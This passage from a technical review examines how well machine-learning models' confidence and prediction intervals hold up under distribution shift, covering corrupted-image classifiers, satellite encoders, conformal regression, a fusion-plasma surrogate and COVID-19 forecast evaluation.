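Coverage shows the direction of these errors, which ECE does not. In 2021, Kompa and colleagues used the predictions published by Ovadia and colleagues to form a 95% prediction set for each image. Coverage clearly below 95% means overconfidence, while coverage slightly above 95% is weak evidence of calibration.

All methods had very high coverage on clean images, but coverage fell as the corruption intensified. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ensembles and dropout still reached 95% coverage in at least half of their tests up to the third of the five intensities. Prediction sets grew as the images got worse, but on ImageNet no method enlarged them enough to keep the coverage it had on clean images. The networks became less confident, but their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so they were still overconfident.

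Kompa and colleagues suggest that the width of the sets could serve as a rough warning of shift, since measuring it requires no labels. When they moved handwritten digits sideways across the frame, the width of the sets from variational inference had a correlation of 0.9 with the size of the shift. But a stronger corruption does not always have a larger effect. As they rotated the digits, coverage fell at first and rose again beyond about 120 degrees, probably because a 0 or an 8 looks the same upside down.

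How well ensembles perform also depends on the task. On nine regression datasets with no deliberate shift, Kompa and colleagues found that ensembles and dropout had much poorer coverage than several other methods. They based the ensemble's interval on the spread of 40 networks' point predictions, which reflects disagreement between the networks but leaves out noise in the outcome.

### Images of no known class

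Ovadia and colleagues tested entropy on images that had no correct label. They trained classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST and then showed them letters from Not-MNIST. Most methods gave these images very low entropy and high confidence, so a monitor that relies on a rise in entropy would have missed most of the letters.

Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 did better when given photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, and ensembles also gave high entropy. The two last-layer methods did worse than the plain network.

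An entropy threshold can detect unfamiliar images only if their entropy is clearly higher than that of familiar ones. A temperature above 1 raises entropy on every image, so it can raise the values for house numbers without separating them much better from the photographs the classifier knows. In a parallel test on newsgroup posts, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on posts from topics missing from the training data, while temperature scaling hardly increased entropy on those posts.

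### How ensembling can turn overconfidence into underconfidence

In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues compared newer methods under naturally occurring shifts, using datasets from WILDS, where the test data come from new places, times or experimental batches. They found that combining several models almost always reduced overconfidence, but that the combination tended to become underconfident when the single models were already fairly well calibrated. In such a case, an unsigned ECE shows only that the error has grown, so they introduced the signed version.

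The effect follows from how an ensemble averages. Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that member $m$ of $M$ gives to class $k$. Then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{mk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_{mk}.$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. If one network assigns 0.9 to cat and another assigns 0.2 to cat and 0.8 to dog, their average confidence is 0.85 but the ensemble's is only 0.55. Ensembles of image classifiers are usually also more accurate than their members. Both effects lower the signed error, which is confidence minus accuracy, so an error that was near zero before ensembling becomes negative.

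In one dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, a model has to recognise 182 species at locations it has never seen. The best calibrated single model on this dataset used the Laplace approximation, which estimates the uncertainty of the last layer's weights after ordinary training. An ensemble of such models was the most underconfident ensemble. On the other two image classification datasets (satellite images from other years and microscope images from new laboratory batches), the same approximation tended to be overconfident. Knowing which method was used is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will be over- or underconfident in a new context.

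Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles gave almost no benefit when they adapted pretrained text models. They suspect that the ensemble members all started from the same weights and stayed close together, so their predictions differed too little for averaging to help.

### Encoders for satellite images

Many image systems now use a large pretrained network, called an encoder, to turn an image into a list of numbers. Developers leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier, called the head, on those numbers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well such systems stay calibrated on satellite and aerial images. They also audited 152 papers on satellite-image models and found that none reported a calibration metric.

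They compared 16 encoders. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and one was an untrained baseline with random filters. They then trained a linear head for each of four classification datasets, and a small decoder for each of five datasets that require a label for every pixel, such as cloud, field or building.

The test images were then corrupted with simulated cloud with shadows, sensor noise or motion blur, at five severities. Cloud covered from about 20% of the pixels to the whole image. The pixel-labelling tests omitted cloud because the task in one of those datasets is to find clouds. The table shows the classification results, averaged over the four datasets.

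| Condition | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-pretrained | ECE, ImageNet-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

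The signed error was positive for almost every encoder and grew with severity, which means the encoders were overconfident. When confidence exceeds accuracy, ECE is close to the signed error, so adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough average confidence. By this estimate, confidence under cloud corruption fell from about 0.69 at severity 3 to 0.65 at severity 5, while accuracy fell from 0.34 to 0.15. Under sensor noise, confidence stayed near 0.75 even when accuracy was close to chance.

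The satellite-pretrained encoders had a higher average ECE than the others at every severity of every corruption. A difference in inputs does not explain this. In two of the datasets, each encoder used the spectral bands that gave it the best accuracy, but the other two contain only red, green and blue (RGB) images, so every encoder received the same data. On those two, the groups had nearly the same ECE on clean images, 0.023 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.024 for the others. At cloud severity 3, ECE was 0.44 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.25 for the others.

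Clean ECE was also little help in choosing an encoder. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by clean ECE and by ECE at cloud severity 3, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They found a τ of 0.07. Between the rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5, τ was 0.72, so the encoders did differ consistently under cloud.

The averages in the table also hide differences between datasets. At the lowest severity of sensor noise, the satellite-pretrained encoders had an average ECE of 0.29 over all four datasets but only 0.03 on the two RGB ones, so the other two must have averaged about 0.55. Lehmann and colleagues set the noise separately for each type of sensor, and the same severity damaged calibration much more on some images than on others.

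In the pixel-labelling tests, ECE also rose more for satellite-pretrained encoders. At the highest severity of motion blur, it averaged 4.8 times its clean value, compared with 3.5 times for the other encoders. With sensor noise, the factors were 8.3 and 7.3, and individual encoders varied widely.

### A possible reason for the unchanged confidence

Lehmann and colleagues also measured how well the relative positions of images in the encoder's output are preserved under corruption, on a scale where 1 means no change. The average was 0.82 for satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.61 for the others. If the output hardly changes, the head receives nearly the same numbers as for a clean image, so its confidence is unlikely to fall much. The satellite-pretrained encoders also had a larger share of images whose representation moved more than the median and which the head misclassified with a confidence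 above 0.9 (14% against 6%).

This evidence is correlational, and one encoder does not fit the pattern. Panopticon, trained to accept images from any sensor, had a stable output but the smallest share of such errors. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Training on ordinary photographs often includes artificially blurred and recoloured images, which may have prepared those encoders for the test. The results therefore do not establish that satellite imagery itself causes the overconfidence.

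Lehmann and colleagues suggest that changes in the encoder's output could reveal a shift when confidence does not. Monitoring these changes would require no labels, but the signal may be weakest where overconfidence is worst, because the encoders with the most stable outputs tended to make the most confident errors.

### Corrections fitted on clean images

The team tried three corrections on the classification datasets. The first was temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images. At cloud severity 3, it left the average ECE almost unchanged for satellite-pretrained encoders (0.400 before and 0.403 after) and raised it from 0.241 to 0.251 for ImageNet-pretrained ones. Some encoders changed more than these averages, with one encoder's ECE falling by 0.066 and another's rising by 0.069.

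Swin-Tiny had the largest increase. Without temperature scaling, it had been the best calibrated encoder under cloud, with an ECE of 0.09 at severity 3, but had the highest ECE of all 16 on clean images. A temperature fitted on clean data can increase overconfidence only if it is below 1, so the head was underconfident on clean images. Swin-Tiny had been well calibrated under cloud partly because this underconfidence offset the overconfidence that cloud caused, and temperature scaling removed that offset.

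Lehmann and colleagues report log loss only as the change each correction made. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.20 on average, but almost all of that drop comes from one encoder, Prithvi, whose log loss fell by 3.28. Without Prithvi the average change is close to zero, and across all 16 encoders log loss fell for eight and rose for eight. The average is therefore weak evidence that ECE missed a general improvement.

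At severity 5, Prithvi's uncorrected predictions had a higher log loss than equal probabilities for all classes would have had. Temperature scaling reduced the log loss by 4.94, so the original value was at least that high, while equal probabilities would have given only 3.81 even on the dataset with the most classes, which has 45. Prithvi's ECE fell by only 0.057, from 0.70. Softening the most extreme probabilities can therefore greatly reduce log loss and still leave a model badly overconfident.

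The second correction, an ensemble of five heads, reduced ECE by 0.024 on average at cloud severity 3, much less than earlier results for ensembles might suggest. All five heads used the output of the same frozen encoder, whereas Ovadia and colleagues averaged ten complete networks. If the encoder produces nearly the same output for a clouded image as for a clear one, the heads' predictions are unlikely to differ much. Even the small gain is hard to interpret, because the team trained the ensemble's heads with a different optimiser from the one used for the single head.

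The third was a Gaussian-process head, which learns a distribution over possible functions from the encoder's output to the classes, so its predictions include uncertainty about the function itself. At high cloud severity it roughly halved ECE with similar accuracy, but on clean images its ECE was 0.108, compared with 0.036 for the linear head. Both changes would be expected if the new head were less confident on all images. For an operator who rarely encounters severe cloud, the worse calibration on clear days could outweigh the improvement on cloudy ones.

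### Why abstention did not rescue accuracy

Lehmann and colleagues also simulated abstention at a 90% prediction rate, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions. This raised accuracy on the remaining predictions for clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as corruption increased and became slightly negative for a few encoders.

Part of this decline follows from the drop in accuracy itself. If a model with accuracy $a$ withholds one in ten predictions and all of them are wrong, its accuracy on the rest is $a/0.9$. Even a perfect ranking of the images by confidence could therefore raise accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points on clean images, where accuracy is 0.84, and by at most 1.7 points at cloud severity 5, where it is 0.15.

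Lehmann and colleagues also measured how well confidence ranks answers across all prediction rates, rather than at a single one. They plotted the error rate against the prediction rate and calculated how far the area under the curve exceeds that of an ideal ranking, in which every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. This excess rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3, which means confidence had become much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

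Abstention fails when wrong answers have the same confidence as right ones. Overconfidence alone would not cause this. If confidence were too high by the same amount on every image, the wrong answers could still have the lowest confidence, and abstention would work as before. Calibration error and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones therefore need separate checks.

### Simulated corruption and real change

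A fair objection to all tests of this kind is that an artificial blur is unlike the shifts a deployed system meets. Seligmann and colleagues chose WILDS for this reason. A new country or hospital may change the equipment, the population and the frequency of each class at once, whereas a simulated corruption changes only the pixels. Lehmann and colleagues accept that their corruptions only approximate real ones.

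Results at the highest severities also exaggerate the practical problem, because an analyst would probably discard an image entirely under cloud, and few organisations would keep using a classifier with an accuracy of 0.08. The mild severities are more relevant. At the lowest cloud severity, with about a fifth of the pixels affected, the average ECE was 0.12 for satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.09 for the others, roughly two to four times the clean values. Under the mildest motion blur, the average ECE hardly rose.

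Results on natural shifts partly agree with the simulations. Many models were also overconfident on WILDS, but some were underconfident, which hardly occurred under heavy simulated corruption. For satellite images, Lehmann and colleagues point to EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner with unfamiliar regions, sensors and periods. Every model tested on it lost roughly 15 to 20% of its performance, and pretraining on satellite images again gave no advantage over ImageNet. EarthShift measures only accuracy, so it supports the claim that encoders pretrained on satellite images are no more robust, but it cannot show whether they are more overconfident.

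Newer pretraining did not consistently improve calibration in the tests by Lehmann and colleagues. DINOv3, released in 2025, learns from images without labels. A large network trained this way on ordinary photographs had an ECE of 0.26 at cloud severity 3, almost the same as the 0.27 of ResNet-50, a design from 2016. Its ECE was much lower than ResNet-50's under sensor noise of the same severity (0.28 against 0.44) and about the same under motion blur. The version trained on satellite images was worse than ResNet-50 in all three conditions. These figures apply to frozen encoders with a linear head. Retraining the encoders on the task itself, which Lehmann and colleagues did not do, could improve or worsen their calibration under shift.

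## Quantities estimated from images: 90% intervals in new places

Many image models output a number instead of a class, such as the volume of a heart chamber or the area of a skin lesion. They usually report uncertainty as a prediction interval, so coverage directly shows over- or underconfidence. Developers can adjust the intervals until they contain exactly 90% of the true values in a held-out set. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested whether this adjustment still works on images from other countries, other hospitals or a different range of values.

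### How conformal prediction sets the width

Split conformal prediction can turn any model's estimates into intervals. The developer trains the model on one part of the data, applies it to a second part kept for calibration, and sorts the absolute errors by size. With 99 calibration cases, the 90th smallest error becomes the half-width $q$ of every future 90% interval:

$$C(x) = [\hat{y}(x) - q,\ \hat{y}(x) + q],$$

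where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the estimate for input $x$. With $n$ cases, $q$ is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $0.9\,(n+1)$ rounded up.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This guarantee doesn't require Gaussian errors or an accurate model.

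This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a shift violates this assumption. If errors tend to be larger at a new hospital, the new error has more than a 10% chance of being among the ten largest, while $q$ stays the same.

In this basic version all intervals have the same width. Other methods let the width vary with the image. In quantile regression, for example, a network outputs a lower limit $L(x)$ and an upper limit $U(x)$. Conformal prediction can correct these limits too, using the score

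$$E = \max\{L(x)-y,\ y-U(x)\},$$

which is positive if the true value $y$ lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. Moving both limits outwards by the 90% quantile of the calibration scores gives the required coverage. If that quantile is negative, the intervals shrink. Gustafsson and colleagues applied this correction to every method they tested, so all the intervals covered 90% of the validation images.

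### Coverage on twelve datasets

The study used twelve datasets of small images (64 by 64 pixels), with between 6,592 and 20,614 training images each. All the models used a residual network with 34 layers. Five methods gave an interval for every image:

- a plain network with conformal intervals of fixed width
- an ensemble of five plain networks, with intervals based on their disagreement
- a Gaussian network, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation
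- an ensemble of five Gaussian networks
- quantile regression

Another five methods added an option to abstain. The table shows the coverage of the 90% intervals for the methods that always answered.

| Quantity | Test images | Plain conformal | Gaussian ensemble | Range over five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | Same range as in training | 91% | 90% | 90–91% |
| Number of cells | Also lower and higher counts | 55% | 59% | 50–59% |
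| Number of cells | Also a gap in the middle | 64% | 71% | 64–71% |
| Angle of a chair | Same range as in training | 91% | 91% | 90–91% |
| Angle of a chair | Also smaller and larger angles | 62% | 62% | 61–66% |
| Angle of a chair | Also a gap in the middle | 66% | 73% | 66–75% |
| Wealth of a region | Other African countries | 87% | 87% | 82–87% |
| Brain tumour area | Other scans, same collection | 89% | 87% | 87–89% |
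| Heart chamber volume | Before contraction, not after | 60% | 80% | 60–80% |
| Skin lesion area | Australia, not Austria | 71% | 82% | 71–82% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Tissue from another institution | 84% | 55% | 55–84% |
| Building area | Rural Austria, not two US cities | 64% | 81% | 64–81% |

The cell and chair images are synthetic, and the other six datasets are real. Coverage was close to 90% on the two datasets without a shift and below 90% for every method on all the others, so every method was overconfident under shift. The results for 80% and 95% intervals were similar.

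The two mildest cases, regional wealth and brain tumours, had coverage of 82 to 89%. The tumour dataset has almost no shift, because Gustafsson and colleagues split one collection of scans at random. Its roughly 6,000 validation images come from only about a hundred scans, and images from the same scan resemble each other. A shortfall of one to three percentage points from the 90% target could therefore be due to chance.

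The shift in the heart dataset is in the range of the target rather than the hospital. The networks were trained on hearts that had just contracted and tested on hearts about to contract, which have a larger volume.

No method was reliably the best. The Gaussian ensemble had the highest coverage on hearts, skin and buildings, but the lowest on tissue, where plain conformal intervals reached 84% and the ensemble of plain networks 81%. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this reversal. In general, coverage fell most where the estimates became much less accurate, although tissue was again an exception. When the team replaced the rural Austrian images with images from Vienna or from a county in Washington State, they found no clear trend in coverage with geographical distance.

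Newer methods have not removed the problem, at least on tables of engineering data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven datasets, using nominal 95% intervals. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under severe shifts, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. There was again no consistent ranking of the methods. Gains from tuning on the original data did not help in choosing a method either, because they had almost no correlation (0.04) with gains under severe shift.

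### Familiar and unfamiliar values in one test set

In the chair dataset, overall coverage may obscure much lower coverage at unfamiliar angles. The training images show chairs at angles between 15 and 75 degrees, and the test images are spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, so two thirds of them fall within the training range. If coverage stayed at 90% in that range, those images would contribute 60 percentage points to overall coverage. The Gaussian ensemble's overall coverage was 61.7%, which would leave coverage of only about 5% for the other third.

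The same calculation applies to the cell counts. Training images contained 51 to 150 cells and test images 1 to 200. If the test counts are evenly spread and coverage is 90% within the training range, the Gaussian ensemble's overall coverage of 59% implies about 27% outside it. The distance estimator had nearly the same coverage in night rain (58.9%), but there all the errors had doubled.

Gustafsson and colleagues also created three intermediate versions of the cell test set, each with a wider range of counts than the last. Coverage fell at every step, as it did in a similar series for the chairs. These series differ from the corruption tests on classifiers, which degraded every image. The share of cell images outside the training range rose from zero to about 21, 34, 43 and 50%. That alone would lower overall coverage at each step, even if coverage inside the range and coverage outside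 it each stayed constant.

### Why width needs coverage beside it

The width of a method's intervals on validation images was no guide to how well they would cover test images after a shift. On tissue, the Gaussian network's intervals had an average width of 1,212 pixels on validation images, compared with 994 for plain conformal prediction, but they covered only 59% of the test images, compared with 84% for conformal prediction. On hearts, the Gaussian ensemble had the narrowest intervals on validation images and the highest coverage on test images.

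*SteelAgent* (2026), on predicting the strength of steel, reports 90% intervals that covered only 37.6% of cases from a new data source. It warns that a wide interval alone is little assurance of calibration on such a source. The width may also fail to respond to the shift. Lawal and colleagues found that intervals from models that use decision trees stopped changing beyond the training range.

Gaussian processes in the same tests were sometimes under-confident when the shift was severe. Their intervals achieved full coverage, but only by being twice as wide as the entire range of the quantity.

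A classifier's small prediction sets can mislead in the same way as narrow intervals. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models on patients from another hospital dataset. Two of the models gave a single class for at least 99% of the patients, but coverage was 22 to 25% instead of the nominal 90%, so most of those single answers were wrong.

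Without a shift, intervals that adapt to the input can be better than fixed ones. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for critical heat flux, the heat flow at which boiling water stops cooling a surface effectively. At a nominal level of 95%, the adaptive intervals averaged 22.8% of the estimate in width and covered 96.9% of the test cases, while the fixed ones averaged 31.4% and covered 93.1%. With only 300 calibration cases, chance could explain much of the difference in coverage, but the difference in width is large. The tissue results show that a network can also adapt the widths wrongly in a new place.

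### What abstention added

In selective prediction, the model gives an interval only when an uncertainty score is below a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of validation images scored above it, and calculated coverage only for the images that received an interval.

One of their scores was the variance predicted by the Gaussian network. A Gaussian forecast's entropy depends only on its variance, so using this score to reject images amounts to an alarm based on entropy. On tissue from the new institution, the alarm rejected only 0.1% of the images, fewer than on familiar tissue, although coverage was just 59%. In the cell test with a gap, it rejected only 2.5% of the images, though half should have had counts missing from the training data. It rejected 31% of the heart images, but the intervals for the rest still covered only 75% of the true values. High entropy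 became rarer in the first two tests and more common in the third, and the network was overconfident in all three.

A better score measured how unusual an image's internal features were. The team fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of the training images and rejected images whose features fell in low-density regions. When cell counts extended beyond the training range, rejecting these images raised the Gaussian network's coverage from 54 to 89%, at a prediction rate of 54%. On hearts, coverage rose only from 73 to 75%, while the prediction rate fell to 71%.

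The results differ because the original intervals would have covered only about 14% of the rejected cell images but about 68% of the rejected heart images, as calculated from these averages. On hearts, the intervals did almost as well on the images the score rejected as on the rest. Across the five selective methods, every improvement in average coverage error came with a lower prediction rate, so reporting coverage without the prediction rate would make the most cautious method look best.

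### Predicting instability in a new fusion machine

A more recent case involves tokamaks, fusion devices that use magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. If the plasma starts to drift up or down, the control system needs an estimate of how fast the drift will grow. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate this growth rate from a map of the plasma's cross-section and other measurements. The network replaces a physics solver that takes about three minutes per case.

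The training data combined measured plasma states from the Alcator C-Mod machine with simulated ones for another machine, SPARC. The team based the intervals on the disagreement among five networks. They also examined an extrapolation region of SPARC cases with an especially elongated cross-section or high plasma pressure.

| Test cases | Coverage, 90% intervals | Coverage, 95% intervals | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
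| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% | 0.031 |
| SPARC | 86.8% | 92.3% | 0.047 |
| SPARC, extrapolation region | 81.4% | 88.7% | 0.089 |

The intervals widened in the extrapolation region, but not enough, and coverage fell short by 8.6 and 6.3 percentage points. On C-Mod, coverage is within one point of both nominal levels, but the average gap over all levels is 3.1 points, so the gaps at some other levels must be larger.

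These failures are mild compared with those on images, but the test was also easier. SPARC cases were part of the training data, and the "true" growth rates came from the solver, so the figures don't measure errors in the solver itself. The small difference between C-Mod and the full SPARC test set may also be due to chance, because the 1,524 C-Mod test cases come from only 47 plasma pulses, and cases from the same pulse are not independent.

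Kumar and colleagues also trained the network on C-Mod alone and tested it on SPARC cases similar to those from C-Mod. The average error was 2.3 times as large as with joint training, and the disagreement among the networks was 3.2 times as large. The stated uncertainty thus grew by a larger factor than the error, which is a good sign, but only coverage could show whether the uncertainty was large enough.

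### Average coverage and coverage in each context

Because the conformal guarantee holds only on average, some groups can have much lower coverage than others. Lawal and colleagues found that, under mild shifts, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. Average coverage can also be good when the interval widths are uninformative. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) gave random uncertainties to estimates of object positions in images, and a standard recalibration method made them look almost perfectly calibrated.

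Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual image, because the exact same image almost never occurs twice. Outcomes for one image could differ completely from those for similar images, and no finite sample would reveal it. To guarantee coverage even in that case, a method would have to give intervals of unlimited length. Coverage can be guaranteed for groups of images because each group contains many cases.

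A developer can calculate a separate $q$ for each hospital or weather condition. The 90% guarantee then holds within each group if its new cases are exchangeable with its calibration cases. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases with known true outcomes for its 90% interval to have finite length. With 99 calibration cases, actual coverage typically varies by about three percentage points. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting a new calibration set for each domain.

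That paper also warns about changes in class frequency. Suppose prediction sets cover 97% of healthy patients and 62% of sick ones. If 20% of patients are sick, overall coverage is 90%. At a clinic where half are sick, it falls to 79.5%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

**Reweighting.** If only the distribution of inputs has changed, calibration cases that resemble the new data can count more. The weight $w(x)$ is the density of input $x$ in the new data divided by its density in the calibration data. For example, if 10% of 1,000 calibration scenes are at night and a car now drives only at night, the 100 night scenes get a weight of 10 and the others get zero. For a new input $x^*$, the half-width is the smallest $q$ that satisfies

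$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{E_i \le q\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x^*)} \ge 0.9,$$

where $E_i$ is the error of calibration case $i$. If the new input's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, no finite $q$ is large enough and the method has to abstain.

Lawal and colleagues found that, at their nominal level of 95%, the weighted method abstained on 85% of cases under severe shift and on 98% in the datasets that required extrapolation. Using exact instead of estimated weights did not change the abstention rate, because too few calibration cases resembled the new ones. Coverage on the cases the method answered was close to 95% overall, but only 67% on the few concrete samples among them. The method cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because its weights depend only on the inputs.

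**Online adjustment.** When true outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, the half-width can change continuously. A simple rule for 90% intervals increases it by $0.9\,\eta$ after a miss and reduces it by $0.1\,\eta$ after a hit, where $\eta$ is a chosen step size. If $m$ of the first $T$ intervals miss, the half-width moves from $r_0$ to $r_T$, and adding up the steps gives

$$\frac{m}{T} - 0.1 = \frac{r_T - r_0}{\eta\,T}.$$

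If the errors are bounded, so is the half-width, and the right side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The miss rate therefore approaches 10% even if the data are not exchangeable.

But the adjustment takes time. Suppose the distance estimator enters night rain with a half-width of 1.645 m, which is correct for daylight, and $\eta$ is 0.1 m. The half-width would take about 125 scenes on average to reach 3 m, which is still less than the 3.29 m required. The guarantee also covers only the average over time. If a car keeps moving between daylight and rain, its intervals can remain too wide in daylight and too narrow in rain even when the overall miss rate is exactly 10%.

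## Epidemic forecasts in growth, peak and decline

Every new wave of an epidemic is a distribution shift for forecasters. A model fitted while infections are falling must then make forecasts during a new variant, a school holiday or a change in how many people get tested. Forecasters' performance during the COVID-19 pandemic is well documented because dozens of teams in the United States submitted weekly forecasts to a public archive, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, before anyone knew the outcomes.

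Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams issued between August 2020 and December 2021. Each forecast is for the number of cases a place will report in a single week, one to four weeks ahead. About 97% of the forecasts are for single counties, but the analysis by epidemic phase uses the forecasts for the 50 states and Washington, D.C.

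Each forecast in this archive gives seven quantiles, the values that the case count should stay below with probability 2.5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 97.5%. The outermost pair bounds a 95% interval, and the next two pairs bound 80% and 50% intervals. Lopez and colleagues checked each interval against the case count eventually reported.

The two reference forecasts are the Hub's ensemble and the baseline. The ensemble takes the median of all the teams' values at each quantile. The baseline's median is last week's count, and its intervals reflect how much counts have changed from week to week in the past.

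### Coverage by phase

Lopez and colleagues defined the phases using the effective reproduction number $R_t$, the average number of people one infected person goes on to infect at time $t$. An epidemic grows when $R_t$ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. They labelled a week as increasing if $R_t$ had a 90% probability of being above 1, and as decreasing if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. They labelled the remaining weeks according to the phases before and after them. Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase were a peak, weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase were a nadir (a low point), and weeks between two phases of the same kind were given the same label as those phases.

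Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts for states and territories had coverage below 50%. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention posted its last case forecasts in December 2021. In most places, the reported number of cases lay outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon.

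Nearly all teams had their highest coverage in the nadir phase, and most had coverage below 95% in the other three phases. Over the whole period, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 80% of outcomes (Osthus, Murph and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*).

One team's model, LNQ-ens1, stayed close to nominal coverage in all four phases. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights the team chose by hand each week. However, the team stopped submitting in June 2021, so the model made no forecasts for the Delta or Omicron waves.

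The teams generally forecast too few cases during growth and too many during decline, and forecasts of a further rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. The baseline, which never predicts a trend, still scored better than most teams in both growth and decline. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals. Many teams predicted the direction of cases better than the baseline did, but were overconfident.

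### The weighted interval score

Coverage does not show whether an outcome lay above or below the interval, or how far away it was. The weighted interval score, or WIS, records both. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, used it as their main measure for forecasts of deaths. For a single interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, the score for an outcome $y$ is

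$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The first term is the width of the interval. The second is a penalty for overprediction, which applies when the outcome is below the interval, and the third is a penalty for underprediction. For example, a 50% interval from 40 to 60 has $\alpha = 0.5$. If the outcome is 30, the width contributes 20 and the overprediction penalty is $4 \times 10 = 40$, so the score is 60. (Cramer and colleagues use the same example but call the penalty underprediction, although the forecast was too high.)

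With the factor $2/\alpha$, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the limits they believe. Raising the upper limit by a small amount $d$ adds $d$ to the width and reduces the penalty by $2d/\alpha$ whenever the outcome lies above the limit. The added width equals the expected reduction in penalty when the probability of such an outcome is $\alpha/2$. For a 95% interval this is 2.5%, which is the probability that should lie above the upper limit.

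The WIS combines $K$ intervals with the error of the median $m$. With the usual weights it is

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

Suppose a team forecasts a median of 1,000 cases, with a 50% interval from 900 to 1,100, an 80% interval from 800 to 1,200 and a 95% interval from 700 to 1,300. The table shows the score for three possible outcomes, counting the median's error as over- or underprediction.

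| Reported cases | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 0 | 329 | 359 |
| 500 | 30 | 329 | 0 | 359 |

Outcomes of 1,500 and 500 both fall outside all three intervals and give the same total score, so only the separate penalties for underprediction and overprediction show whether the forecast was too low or too high. If nearly all the penalty in a phase is of one type, the forecasts are biased in that phase. Scoring a whole wave at once can hide this bias, because underprediction during growth and overprediction during decline balance out.

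Comparing the penalties with the interval width also helps to show overconfidence. For a calibrated Gaussian forecast, the average penalty on a 95% interval is about 19% of its width. A much larger ratio means the errors are too big for the stated intervals, whether from bias or scatter.

Like raw log loss, raw WIS has the drawback of rising when the situation gets harder to forecast. It also grows with case counts, so forecasts for a peak score worse than forecasts for a quiet month even if they are equally good in relative terms. Lopez and colleagues therefore compared phases with a regression that adjusted for case counts. Both evaluations also report relative WIS, which divides a model's score by the baseline's after adjusting for which forecasts each team submitted. A value below 1 means the model outperformed the baseline.

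### Why not log loss?

Log loss requires the probability of the exact number of cases that occurred, and seven quantiles do not determine it. In the example above, the forecast gives a total probability of 2.5% to counts above 1,300 but does not specify how that 2.5% is divided among them. If an evaluator spreads it evenly over the next 400 counts, an outcome of 1,500 has a log loss of 9.7. The loss is 12.0 if the evaluator spreads it over the next 4,000 counts, and infinite if over only the next 100. When cases surge, the evaluator's choice would therefore determine the score.

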